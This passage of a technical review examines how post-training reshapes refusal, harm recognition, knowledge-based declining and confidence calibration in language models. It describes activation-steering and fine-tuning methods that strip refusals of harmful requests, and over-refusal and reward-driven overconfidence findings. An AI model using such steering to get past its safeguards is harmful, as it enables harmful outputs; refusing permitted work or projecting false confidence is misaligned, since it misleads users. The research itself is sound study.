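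Individual requests vary a lot around these averages. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the user's message to detect harmful requests, classifying a request as harmful if its score averaged over all layers was positive. This method caught 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. By this measure, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered many harmful requests that they had not represented as harmful. The method correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. The evidence that models refuse requests they represent as harmless is therefore stronger than the evidence that they answer requests they represent as harmful.

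The team also computed a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% and 100%. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A vector that only encourages refusal should leave that answer unchanged, while one that represents harm should change it to "Certainly". The refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged and the harmfulness direction changed it, which is good evidence that the two directions do different things.

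Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers also made models comply with new harmful requests, but it hardly changed their harmfulness scores. This suggests that training changed how the models use their recognition of harm rather than the recognition itself, but the scores don't establish that. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal representation was similarly stable, even though the models had stopped refusing. The refusal score must therefore have failed to capture whatever changed the behaviour, and the harmfulness score could have failed to capture a change too.

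All these models had already gone through post-training, so the results don't show whether post-training created the separation. They do suggest another reason why Du and colleagues found dissimilar refusal directions in base and instruct models. The two directions came from different token positions. If harmfulness dominates at one position and refusal at the other, the directions may represent different things.

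### Refusal and persona

A request can register as harmful and still get an answer if the model is playing a character who answers everything. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They subtracted the average activation under system prompts that describe an evasive assistant from the average under prompts that describe an unrestricted expert. Adding this direction at layer 20 lowered refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. They then tried to restore refusal while the persona direction was still being added. These are the results for Llama:

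| Further change | Refused |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |
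| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that early layers still compute the refusal, and that the persona stops late layers from expressing it.

The experiment's design explains the results at layers 18 and 20. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 can't help, because the researchers add it only at layer 20, and removing it at layer 20 undoes the addition. Removing it at layer 22 restores most refusals, so most of the persona's effect is still reversible at that point. By layer 24, about half of it is irreversible. But a vector added at layer 20 can only act from that layer onwards, whereas a persona that comes from a system prompt can influence every layer and might affect refusal much earlier.

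The persona direction also overlaps with refusal. Several of the "evasive" prompts tell the model to refuse, so subtracting their activations makes the direction partly oppose refusal. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, more than ten times the typical chance value, although Zhong and Li describe the two as approximately orthogonal. A long enough vector with such a cosine could cancel the refusal signal, which would explain why adding the refusal direction back at layer 22 restored some refusals.

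Automated judges classified only 42% of Llama's replies as harmful when the persona was used to overcome its refusals. Another 56% of the replies were neither harmful nor refusals, and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gave models different persona instructions and measured how often they complied with borderline requests. Removing the refusal direction raised OLMo's compliance from 75% to 100% and nearly eliminated the differences between personas. This could mean that personas act through the refusal direction, but personas can't differ in compliance once the model complies with every request. In another test, removing a persona direction from OLMo 3 changed its decision on only one of 100 requests. A strong artificial persona can override refusal, but there is little sign that ordinary refusals depend on a persona direction.

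### Recognising a name

To admit ignorance reliably, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such a signal in the base versions of Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

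The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested these base-model features in the chat version, on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly every time. The steering vector was about twice as long as the activations, so this shows the feature's effect under very strong steering. Editing the weights so that no component could write to the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, which is a better indication that the chat model normally uses the feature. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter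 Gemma and in Llama-3.1-8B.

Fine-tuning seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism, as Ferrando and colleagues conclude. The "unknown" feature already interferes with recall by weakening the attention heads that carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. To reduce false answers, Gemma's developers then included training examples that encourage refusals. The base model might already follow an unknown name with an admission of ignorance, so steering it with the same feature and question format would further test the conclusion that fine-tuning repurposed the mechanism.

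*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In this circuit, declining is the default, and features for familiar names suppress it. As a simple illustration, suppose the model declines whenever

$$2 - 3f > 0$$

where $f$ measures from 0 to 1 how familiar the name is. An invented name with $f = 0.1$ gives 1.7, so the model declines. A famous name with $f = 1$ gives −1, so it answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy might have $f = 0.8$, which gives −0.4, so the model also answers, even if the question is about a paper it knows nothing about. The circuit can therefore cause hallucinations, because recognising a name is not the same as knowing the fact in question.

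In ordinary text, answers usually follow questions, so pretraining is unlikely to teach a model to decline by default. The default probably comes from post-training, while the familiarity signal could come from pretraining. If so, fine-tuning could remove the default without removing the signal. Suppose fine-tuning on examples that answer every question, including those the model lacks the information to answer, lowers the constant in the formula from 2 to 0. The formula now gives −0.3 for the invented name, so the model makes up an answer even though its familiarity signal is still 0.1.

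As with truth, testing this requires a frozen probe, here one that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such probes to test transfer between subject areas in instruct models. Applying one to a base model and each later checkpoint would show whether SFT removed the signal or only stopped the model from expressing it. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment makes the second possibility plausible, but it concerns harm, and recognising ignorance may work differently.

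### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds directly. They wrote 213 sets of four matched questions, such as these requests for a phone number:

| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
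| Safety | A named resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

The comparison used only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Three were instruct versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and the other three were copies of these with further training in both kinds of refusal. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about base models.

For each kind of refusal, the team computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on the answerable questions from its average activation on the matching questions it refused. At the layer where these directions were most closely aligned, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, far above chance.

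Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a remainder, and report lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the remainder. These figures sound like further evidence, but they follow from the cosine. They define the shared direction as the one halfway between the two, so if both have length 1 and their cosine is $c$,

$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

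Two directions with a cosine of 0.70 have a "shared part" of 0.92 and a remainder of 0.39. With a cosine of 0.79, these are 0.95 and 0.32. Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71.

The cosine may not measure only refusal. In the phone-number example, both questions that the model should refuse name a person, and both answerable ones name an institution. The researchers recommended public institutions and official contact points in their instructions for writing the answerable versions, so other sets may follow the same pattern. Both refusal directions would then include a direction that separates individuals from institutions. The team ruled out shared wording as the cause of the similarity, but their check doesn't cover a difference in subject matter. A second collection of 125 matched examples based on XSTest gave a similar cosine, 0.76, in the one model tested.

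### An uneven transfer between probes

The team then trained a probe on each kind of refusal and tested it on the other. Probes trained on safety-based refusal were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge-based refusal, while those trained on knowledge-based refusal were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety-based refusal, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety-based refusal relies more heavily on the shared mechanism.

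But the same asymmetry could arise if both kinds of refusal used exactly the same direction. Suppose every answerable question scores 0 along this direction, unsafe requests score 2 and unanswerable questions score 6. A probe trained on safety puts its cutoff at 1 and classifies all the knowledge questions correctly. A probe trained on knowledge puts its cutoff at 3 and classifies every unsafe request as answerable, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

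The models' results fit this explanation. When tested on the kind of refusal they were trained on, probes were 95% to 96% accurate for knowledge but 82% to 86% for safety, so unanswerable questions probably do lie further from their controls. In four of the six models, the safety probe was more accurate on knowledge questions than on new safety questions. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

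Son and colleagues also propose that a model first commits to refusing and adds the reason in its last layers. They took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share, and measured both kinds of refusal along it at every layer. The values stayed near 0 until the last few layers, where one became positive and the other negative. The opposite signs at the final layer are guaranteed, because the part specific to knowledge is by definition the exact opposite of the part specific to safety. Directions also tend to get longer with depth. In Llama, Zhong and Li's persona vector is about 12 times as long at layer 32 as at layer 20. A difference of constant relative size would therefore look much larger near the end.

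The logit lens gives more direct evidence about why a model refuses. At the final layer of one model, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separates "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The final layers therefore encode different explanations for the two kinds of refusal, but this doesn't show that the decision to refuse comes first.

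### Training one kind of refusal affects the other

The strongest sign of a connection may be how the models behaved after further training. Son and colleagues trained versions of each model on knowledge-based refusals, on safety-based refusals, or on both in sequence. The safety data also included examples meant to reduce over-refusal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Further training | Factual questions (TriviaQA): correct | Wrong | Refused | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
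|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |

Safety training nearly doubled refusals of factual questions. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so on balance the new refusals replaced correct answers, but in Qwen they replaced more wrong answers than correct ones. Knowledge training more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Training on one kind of refusal therefore changed the other, although any fine-tuning might make a model more cautious in general. Refusal rates also depend on how researchers prompt and score the models. Son and colleagues found that the original Llama refused 21% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while Zhao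 and colleagues found that it refused 96%.

The wording of the training data may help explain the connection. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) asks a model each question several times and treats the question as unknown if too few answers are correct. It then trains the model to answer unknown questions with a stock reply that begins "I apologize", much like a safety refusal. If Labunets' argument is right, similar openings should push activations along a similar direction, whatever the reason for refusing. Researchers could test this by training knowledge-based refusals with a distinctive opening and measuring the cosine again. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) relies less on stock replies. It edits each training answer to remove only the claims the model doesn't know, and uses a fixed sentence about insufficient information when too little remains.

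### More refusal without better judgment

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" without getting better at recognising when it doesn't know. In one experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and giving a fixed reward for "I don't know". Before training, the model answered about 70% of the problems correctly. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, the trained models answered at most a fifth of the problems. As with the logic puzzles, training tends to favour "I don't know" when its reward is higher than the average reward for attempting an answer.

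Refusals of unanswerable questions can also increase for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested three vision-language models under different instructions, using harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse whatever "should not be answered", with no criterion, raised refusals almost as much, by 18 to 41 points. In the smallest model, an instruction to refuse only unsafe requests raised refusals by 10 to 13 points. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed refusal rates by up to 15 points.

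The images and questions stayed the same, so these differences reflect how ready the models were to refuse, not how much evidence they had. Post-training raised refusals even more than the instructions did, but it also produced the mixed replies described earlier. To show that a model has become better at recognising its ignorance, researchers must find that its refusals increase more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

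## Confidence and why post-training distorts it

A model that rarely says "I don't know" can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to doubt. A hospital could have a doctor check every answer below 90% confidence, and a search assistant could look up sources only when it is unsure. Both uses require the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

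### Ways to measure confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by its output probabilities or by what it writes, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. The stated number is generated text, so training can change it separately from the probability of the answer.

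The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Longer answers have lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token surname a probability of 0.6, and the second token, given the first, a probability of 1. The product is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0.77, which overstates the model's probability for the name.

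Two other measures describe the model's choice of a single token. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, and a 95% to 5% split gives 0.20. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals $\ln(p_1/p_2)$, or 2.94 for the 95% to 5% split.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. This invented example has 100 answers in three bins:

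| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 (40%) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 18 (60%) | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.095. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. The model in the example answers 66% of the questions correctly, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.66, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which here compares the confidence of correct answers with that of wrong ones, would be 0.5 for this model, no better than chance.

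### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented the problem early, showing that the model's calibration got worse with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for similar measurements in the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none. The recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

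*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters with their instruct versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the instruct models given the same plain prompt, and 0.220 for the instruct models when the prompt used their chat template. Accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 72% for the instruct models with the plain prompt and 73% with the chat template.

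About five-sixths of the increase in ECE was therefore present without the chat template. This share ranged from about half in Llama-3.1-8B to nearly all in Qwen3-4B.

Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage didn't remove the difference. ECE was 0.17 to 0.52 in the base models and 0.41 to 0.71 in the instruct models with their chat templates. These values are high partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately. If a model gives 80% for every option, its percentages imply 3.2 correct answers per question, when there is only one.

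### The own-answer effect

A chat template also tells the model who wrote each piece of text. To see whether this matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and then asked the instruct model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence in three ways:

| Measure of confidence | Average rise in confidence when the answer is the assistant's | Average rise in ECE |
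|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Choice of phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer in all 18 combinations of model and measure. The researchers call this an "ownership bias", but they supplied all four options in turn, so the model had usually not chosen the answer that appeared under its name. The effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation. A plausible cause is that most of the assistant's turns in post-training data are good answers, so the position becomes a sign of quality.

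The effect suggests a simple remedy of presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence. In these tests, that lowered ECE by the amounts in the last column without retraining. However, three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence also lowers ECE. With their chat templates, the models chose the correct option 73% of the time on average, so the benefit could be smaller for answers they choose themselves. Even in this test, lower confidence didn't always help much. In the smaller Qwen3, the probability of "true" fell by 16 points, but ECE fell by only 0.002.

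### Why the training objective matters

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that SFT encourages calibration while reinforcement learning and DPO work against it. For example, suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time and is trained to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is correct. It can't tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones, so it says "Yes" with the same probability $q$ each time.

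Suppose "Yes" is the correct verdict 70% of the time, and the model says "Yes" with probability $q$. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the average loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, so the best model is calibrated. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, the average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best model always says "Yes". A penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep $q$ below 1 but would not bring it back to 0.7.

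In DPO, 70% of the training pairs prefer "Yes" and 30% prefer "No". Let $m$ be the increase since the start of training in the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" over "No". The average loss is

$$-0.7\ln\sigma(\beta m) - 0.3\ln\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.7$, where $m$ is the increase in the model's log-odds of saying "Yes" since the start of DPO training. DPO therefore matches the 70% with $\sigma(\beta m)$, which depends on $\beta$, rather than with the model's own probability of saying "Yes". With $\beta = 0.1$, $m$ is about 8.5, so a model that started at 50% would end up saying "Yes" 99.98% of the time.

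To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 steps on the same data, which covered seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they took confidence from the probabilities of the answer labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are the averages over all tasks:

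| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly gave the best calibration. ECE fell under SFT, GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy and their high confidence.

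The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how well calibrated it was before that. SFT also directly trained the quantity the researchers measured, as in the example above, because the training data included the question about whether an answer was correct. Ordinary SFT teaches a model to imitate good answers and doesn't train it to judge whether an answer is correct.

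Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up sources for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Calibrating the model made it easier to control how often the system did this. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

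The reward can also favour confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.3 for a confident tone. The model then gets the extra 0.3 for sounding sure even when its answer is wrong, so training removes the expressions of doubt that would have warned the user. Leng and colleagues proposed calibrating the reward model itself.

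### Entropy neurons

These arguments explain why post-training might raise confidence, but not which parts of the network change. One candidate is entropy neurons, a group of neurons in the last MLP layer that change how confident a model is while barely affecting which token it ranks highest.

Entropy neurons can lower a model's confidence without directly changing any token's score because the model rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the logit margin between two tokens, the second affects neither token, and the model rescales every activation to length 5. An activation of (3, 0) becomes (5, 0), which gives the preferred token a probability of 99.3%. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 4), the activation becomes (3, 4), which already has length 5, so the margin is 3 and the probability is 95.3%. The margin is smaller because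 the neuron's output takes up part of the fixed length.

Du and colleagues looked for such neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, and selected the ten whose output had the most uniform effect across the vocabulary. Their measure of uniformity was

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_k\left(\frac{u_k\cdot w}{\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

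Here $w$ is the neuron's output vector and $u_k$ is the row of the unembedding for token $k$. A low LogitVar means the neuron raises or lowers the logits of all tokens by similar amounts. The selected neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, and the ratio of their weight size to the logarithm of LogitVar was also similar. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

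This result rules out less than that, because both comparisons use only the weights, and a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it activates. If post-training lowered the entropy neuron's contribution in the example from (0, 4) to (0, 1), the margin would rise from 3 to 4.7 and the probability from 95.3% to 99.1%, even with the same output weights. DPO had this kind of effect on the toxic neurons in GPT-2, whose activation fell while their weights hardly changed. Post-training also usually changes weights very little, so the two lists were likely to overlap heavily anyway.

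Researchers could test this better by recording how active these neurons are in both models on the same prompts. They could then set the neurons in the post-trained model to their base-model activations and measure how much of the difference in confidence disappears.

### The Alignment Paradox

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied the most harmful kind of miscalibration, in which a model is almost certain of a wrong answer. They tested five pairs of base and instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. About 12,500 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

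| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Ratio | Confident answers that were correct, base | Confident answers that were correct, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 96% | 77% |

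The ratios of 10 to 35 overstate the change, because the instruct models were highly confident far more often, including when they were right. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, account for this. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, a calibrated model should get no more than about 5% wrong. The base models got 3% to 4% wrong and the instruct models got 11% to 26% wrong, which is still a serious loss of calibration.

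Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty scoring doesn't explain them. The counts are less reliable. The Llama-3.1-8B base model has 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown by dataset and 63 in a comparison of training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the breakdown gives 92 errors before post-training and 924 after it, a ratio of 10 instead of 35.

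Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training in the main results, but rises from 35.8% to 47.6% in the breakdown. Different prompts might explain this, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures. Confident errors increase by the end of post-training in every version of the results, but the factor ranges from about 3.5, for a Mistral series in the comparison of training stages, to 35. The evidence that confident errors increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

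### Confidence at each stage of training

The comparison of training stages is more informative than the pairs, because it separates the steps of post-training. These are the results for the Tülu 3 models:

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were correct | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
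| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Every stage made the model more confident and reduced the share of its confident answers that were correct. Ordinary SFT reduced entropy the most, so SFT doesn't always produce the good calibration that Xie and colleagues obtained with it.

Average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens in this series, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, the DPO model's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, compared with 3 for the base model. A 41-token answer can have a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 and a total probability of 12%. The model could be very unsure of a name and still count as confident because the words around it were predictable.

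### Weights or chat template

Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template. They gave three instruct models the questions without the template and counted the confident errors again:

| Model | Base | Instruct with template | Instruct without template | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
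| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

Their own counts don't support their conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows that without the template, about half of the increase in confident errors remained in Mistral and much less in the other two models. Confident errors without the template were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so the weights matter, but the template mattered about as much in Mistral and at least as much in the other two.

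Even these shares are uncertain, because the prompts differed in other ways. The base model received an instruction to answer with only the name, followed by two worked examples. The instruct model's prompt without the template contained only the question and "A:", though the paper describes it as identical to the base model's. Without the instruction, the instruct model may have phrased its answers differently, which would change their average token probability.

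Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a fairer comparison in their multiple-choice experiment and attributed most of the miscalibration to the weights. The two results don't necessarily conflict. ECE depends on the size of every gap between confidence and accuracy, while a count of confident errors changes whenever a wrong answer crosses the threshold. If removing the template lowered the confidence of many wrong answers from 0.96 to 0.94, the count would fall sharply and ECE would hardly change.

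### Where in the network confidence grows

Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Mistral-7B to locate the overconfidence. When the model was confidently wrong, the logit margin stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 within a few layers. They conclude that overconfidence arises only in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

The same thing happens when the model is right, and in the base model. On average, the instruct model settled on its final token at layer 28.4 for confident errors and 27.3 for confident correct answers. In the base model, the averages were 27.9 and 27.2. The logit lens can't detect information that later layers have yet to convert into token scores, so these averages show only when an answer becomes visible to it.

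Every group contains only answers with a final confidence of at least 95%, which also guarantees a final margin of at least 2.94 over the next token. The comparison therefore can't show why post-training raises so many more answers to that level of confidence.

An appendix contains evidence of an earlier change, at layer 16, where the instruct model's entropy was 2.72 standard deviations lower than the base model's. Probe results also contradict the claim that confident errors give no early warning. In a version of Mistral trained with ten passes of DPO, a probe separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 24. As with truth, the model contained some information about correctness that its confidence did not reflect.

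### Does DPO push margins to infinity?

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the growth in confidence. In the notation used above, let $m$ be the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The slope of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The gradient is never exactly zero, so every further step increases $m$. Huang and colleagues infer that DPO drives the logit margin towards infinity when the model hasn't learned the fact.

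The slope is correct, but it shrinks quickly. With $\beta = 0.1$, its size is 0.05 when $m$ is 0 and 0.0007 when $m$ is 50. If $m$ could change freely, doubling the number of steps late in training would add only about 7 to it. If the training pairs disagree, $m$ stops growing at a finite value, which was 8.5 in the earlier example where 70% of pairs preferred "Yes". SFT has the same property as DPO, because its loss on a single correct answer also keeps a slope until the probability reaches exactly 1.

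The proof also assumes that the reference model spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. For Mistral, this would mean an entropy of about 10.4, but measured first-token entropy was about 3 in the base model and 0.9 in the instruct model. Finally, $m$ compares two responses in the training data, while the measured margin compares two tokens on a new factual question. The theorem doesn't establish that increasing one increases the other.

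### Limiting the margin

The proposed remedy is to stop training on a pair once its margin is large enough. Huang and colleagues replace $\beta m$ in the DPO loss with the smaller of $\beta m$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max} = M_0\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|\mathcal V|}\right)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token of the response, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain. With the paper's main settings of $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, an entropy of 0.9 gives a ceiling of about 3.5. Training on that pair stops when $m$ reaches 35, by which time the slope has already fallen to 6% of its initial value.

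The researchers compared this method with ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which made 1,615 confident errors before the extra training:

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
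| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline 35% reduction comes from the eighth pass, in what the paper calls a stress test. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. The ceiling mostly prevents the damage that prolonged DPO would cause, and leaves nearly all of the instruct model's existing overconfidence in place. Even with the ceiling, ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

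Methods that don't change the weights also had limited success. Asking the model again helps little. When the researchers resampled Mistral's confident errors with moderate randomness, it gave the same false answer 68% of the time. Telling the model to say "I do not know" when unsure eliminated 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but also 35% of its confident correct answers. The same instruction eliminated only 8% of Mistral's confident errors.

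## New features or reused ones

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose one property in advance, such as truth or refusal, computed a direction for it in each model, and compared the directions. This approach misses concepts that researchers didn't think to look for, and it can't show whether a changed direction is made up of old features or new ones. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders learn thousands of directions from the activations without labels. Researchers use them to study whether post-training gives a model new concepts or changes when the model uses its existing ones.

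### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The entries in the dictionary are called features. In one common version, the calculation has two steps:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

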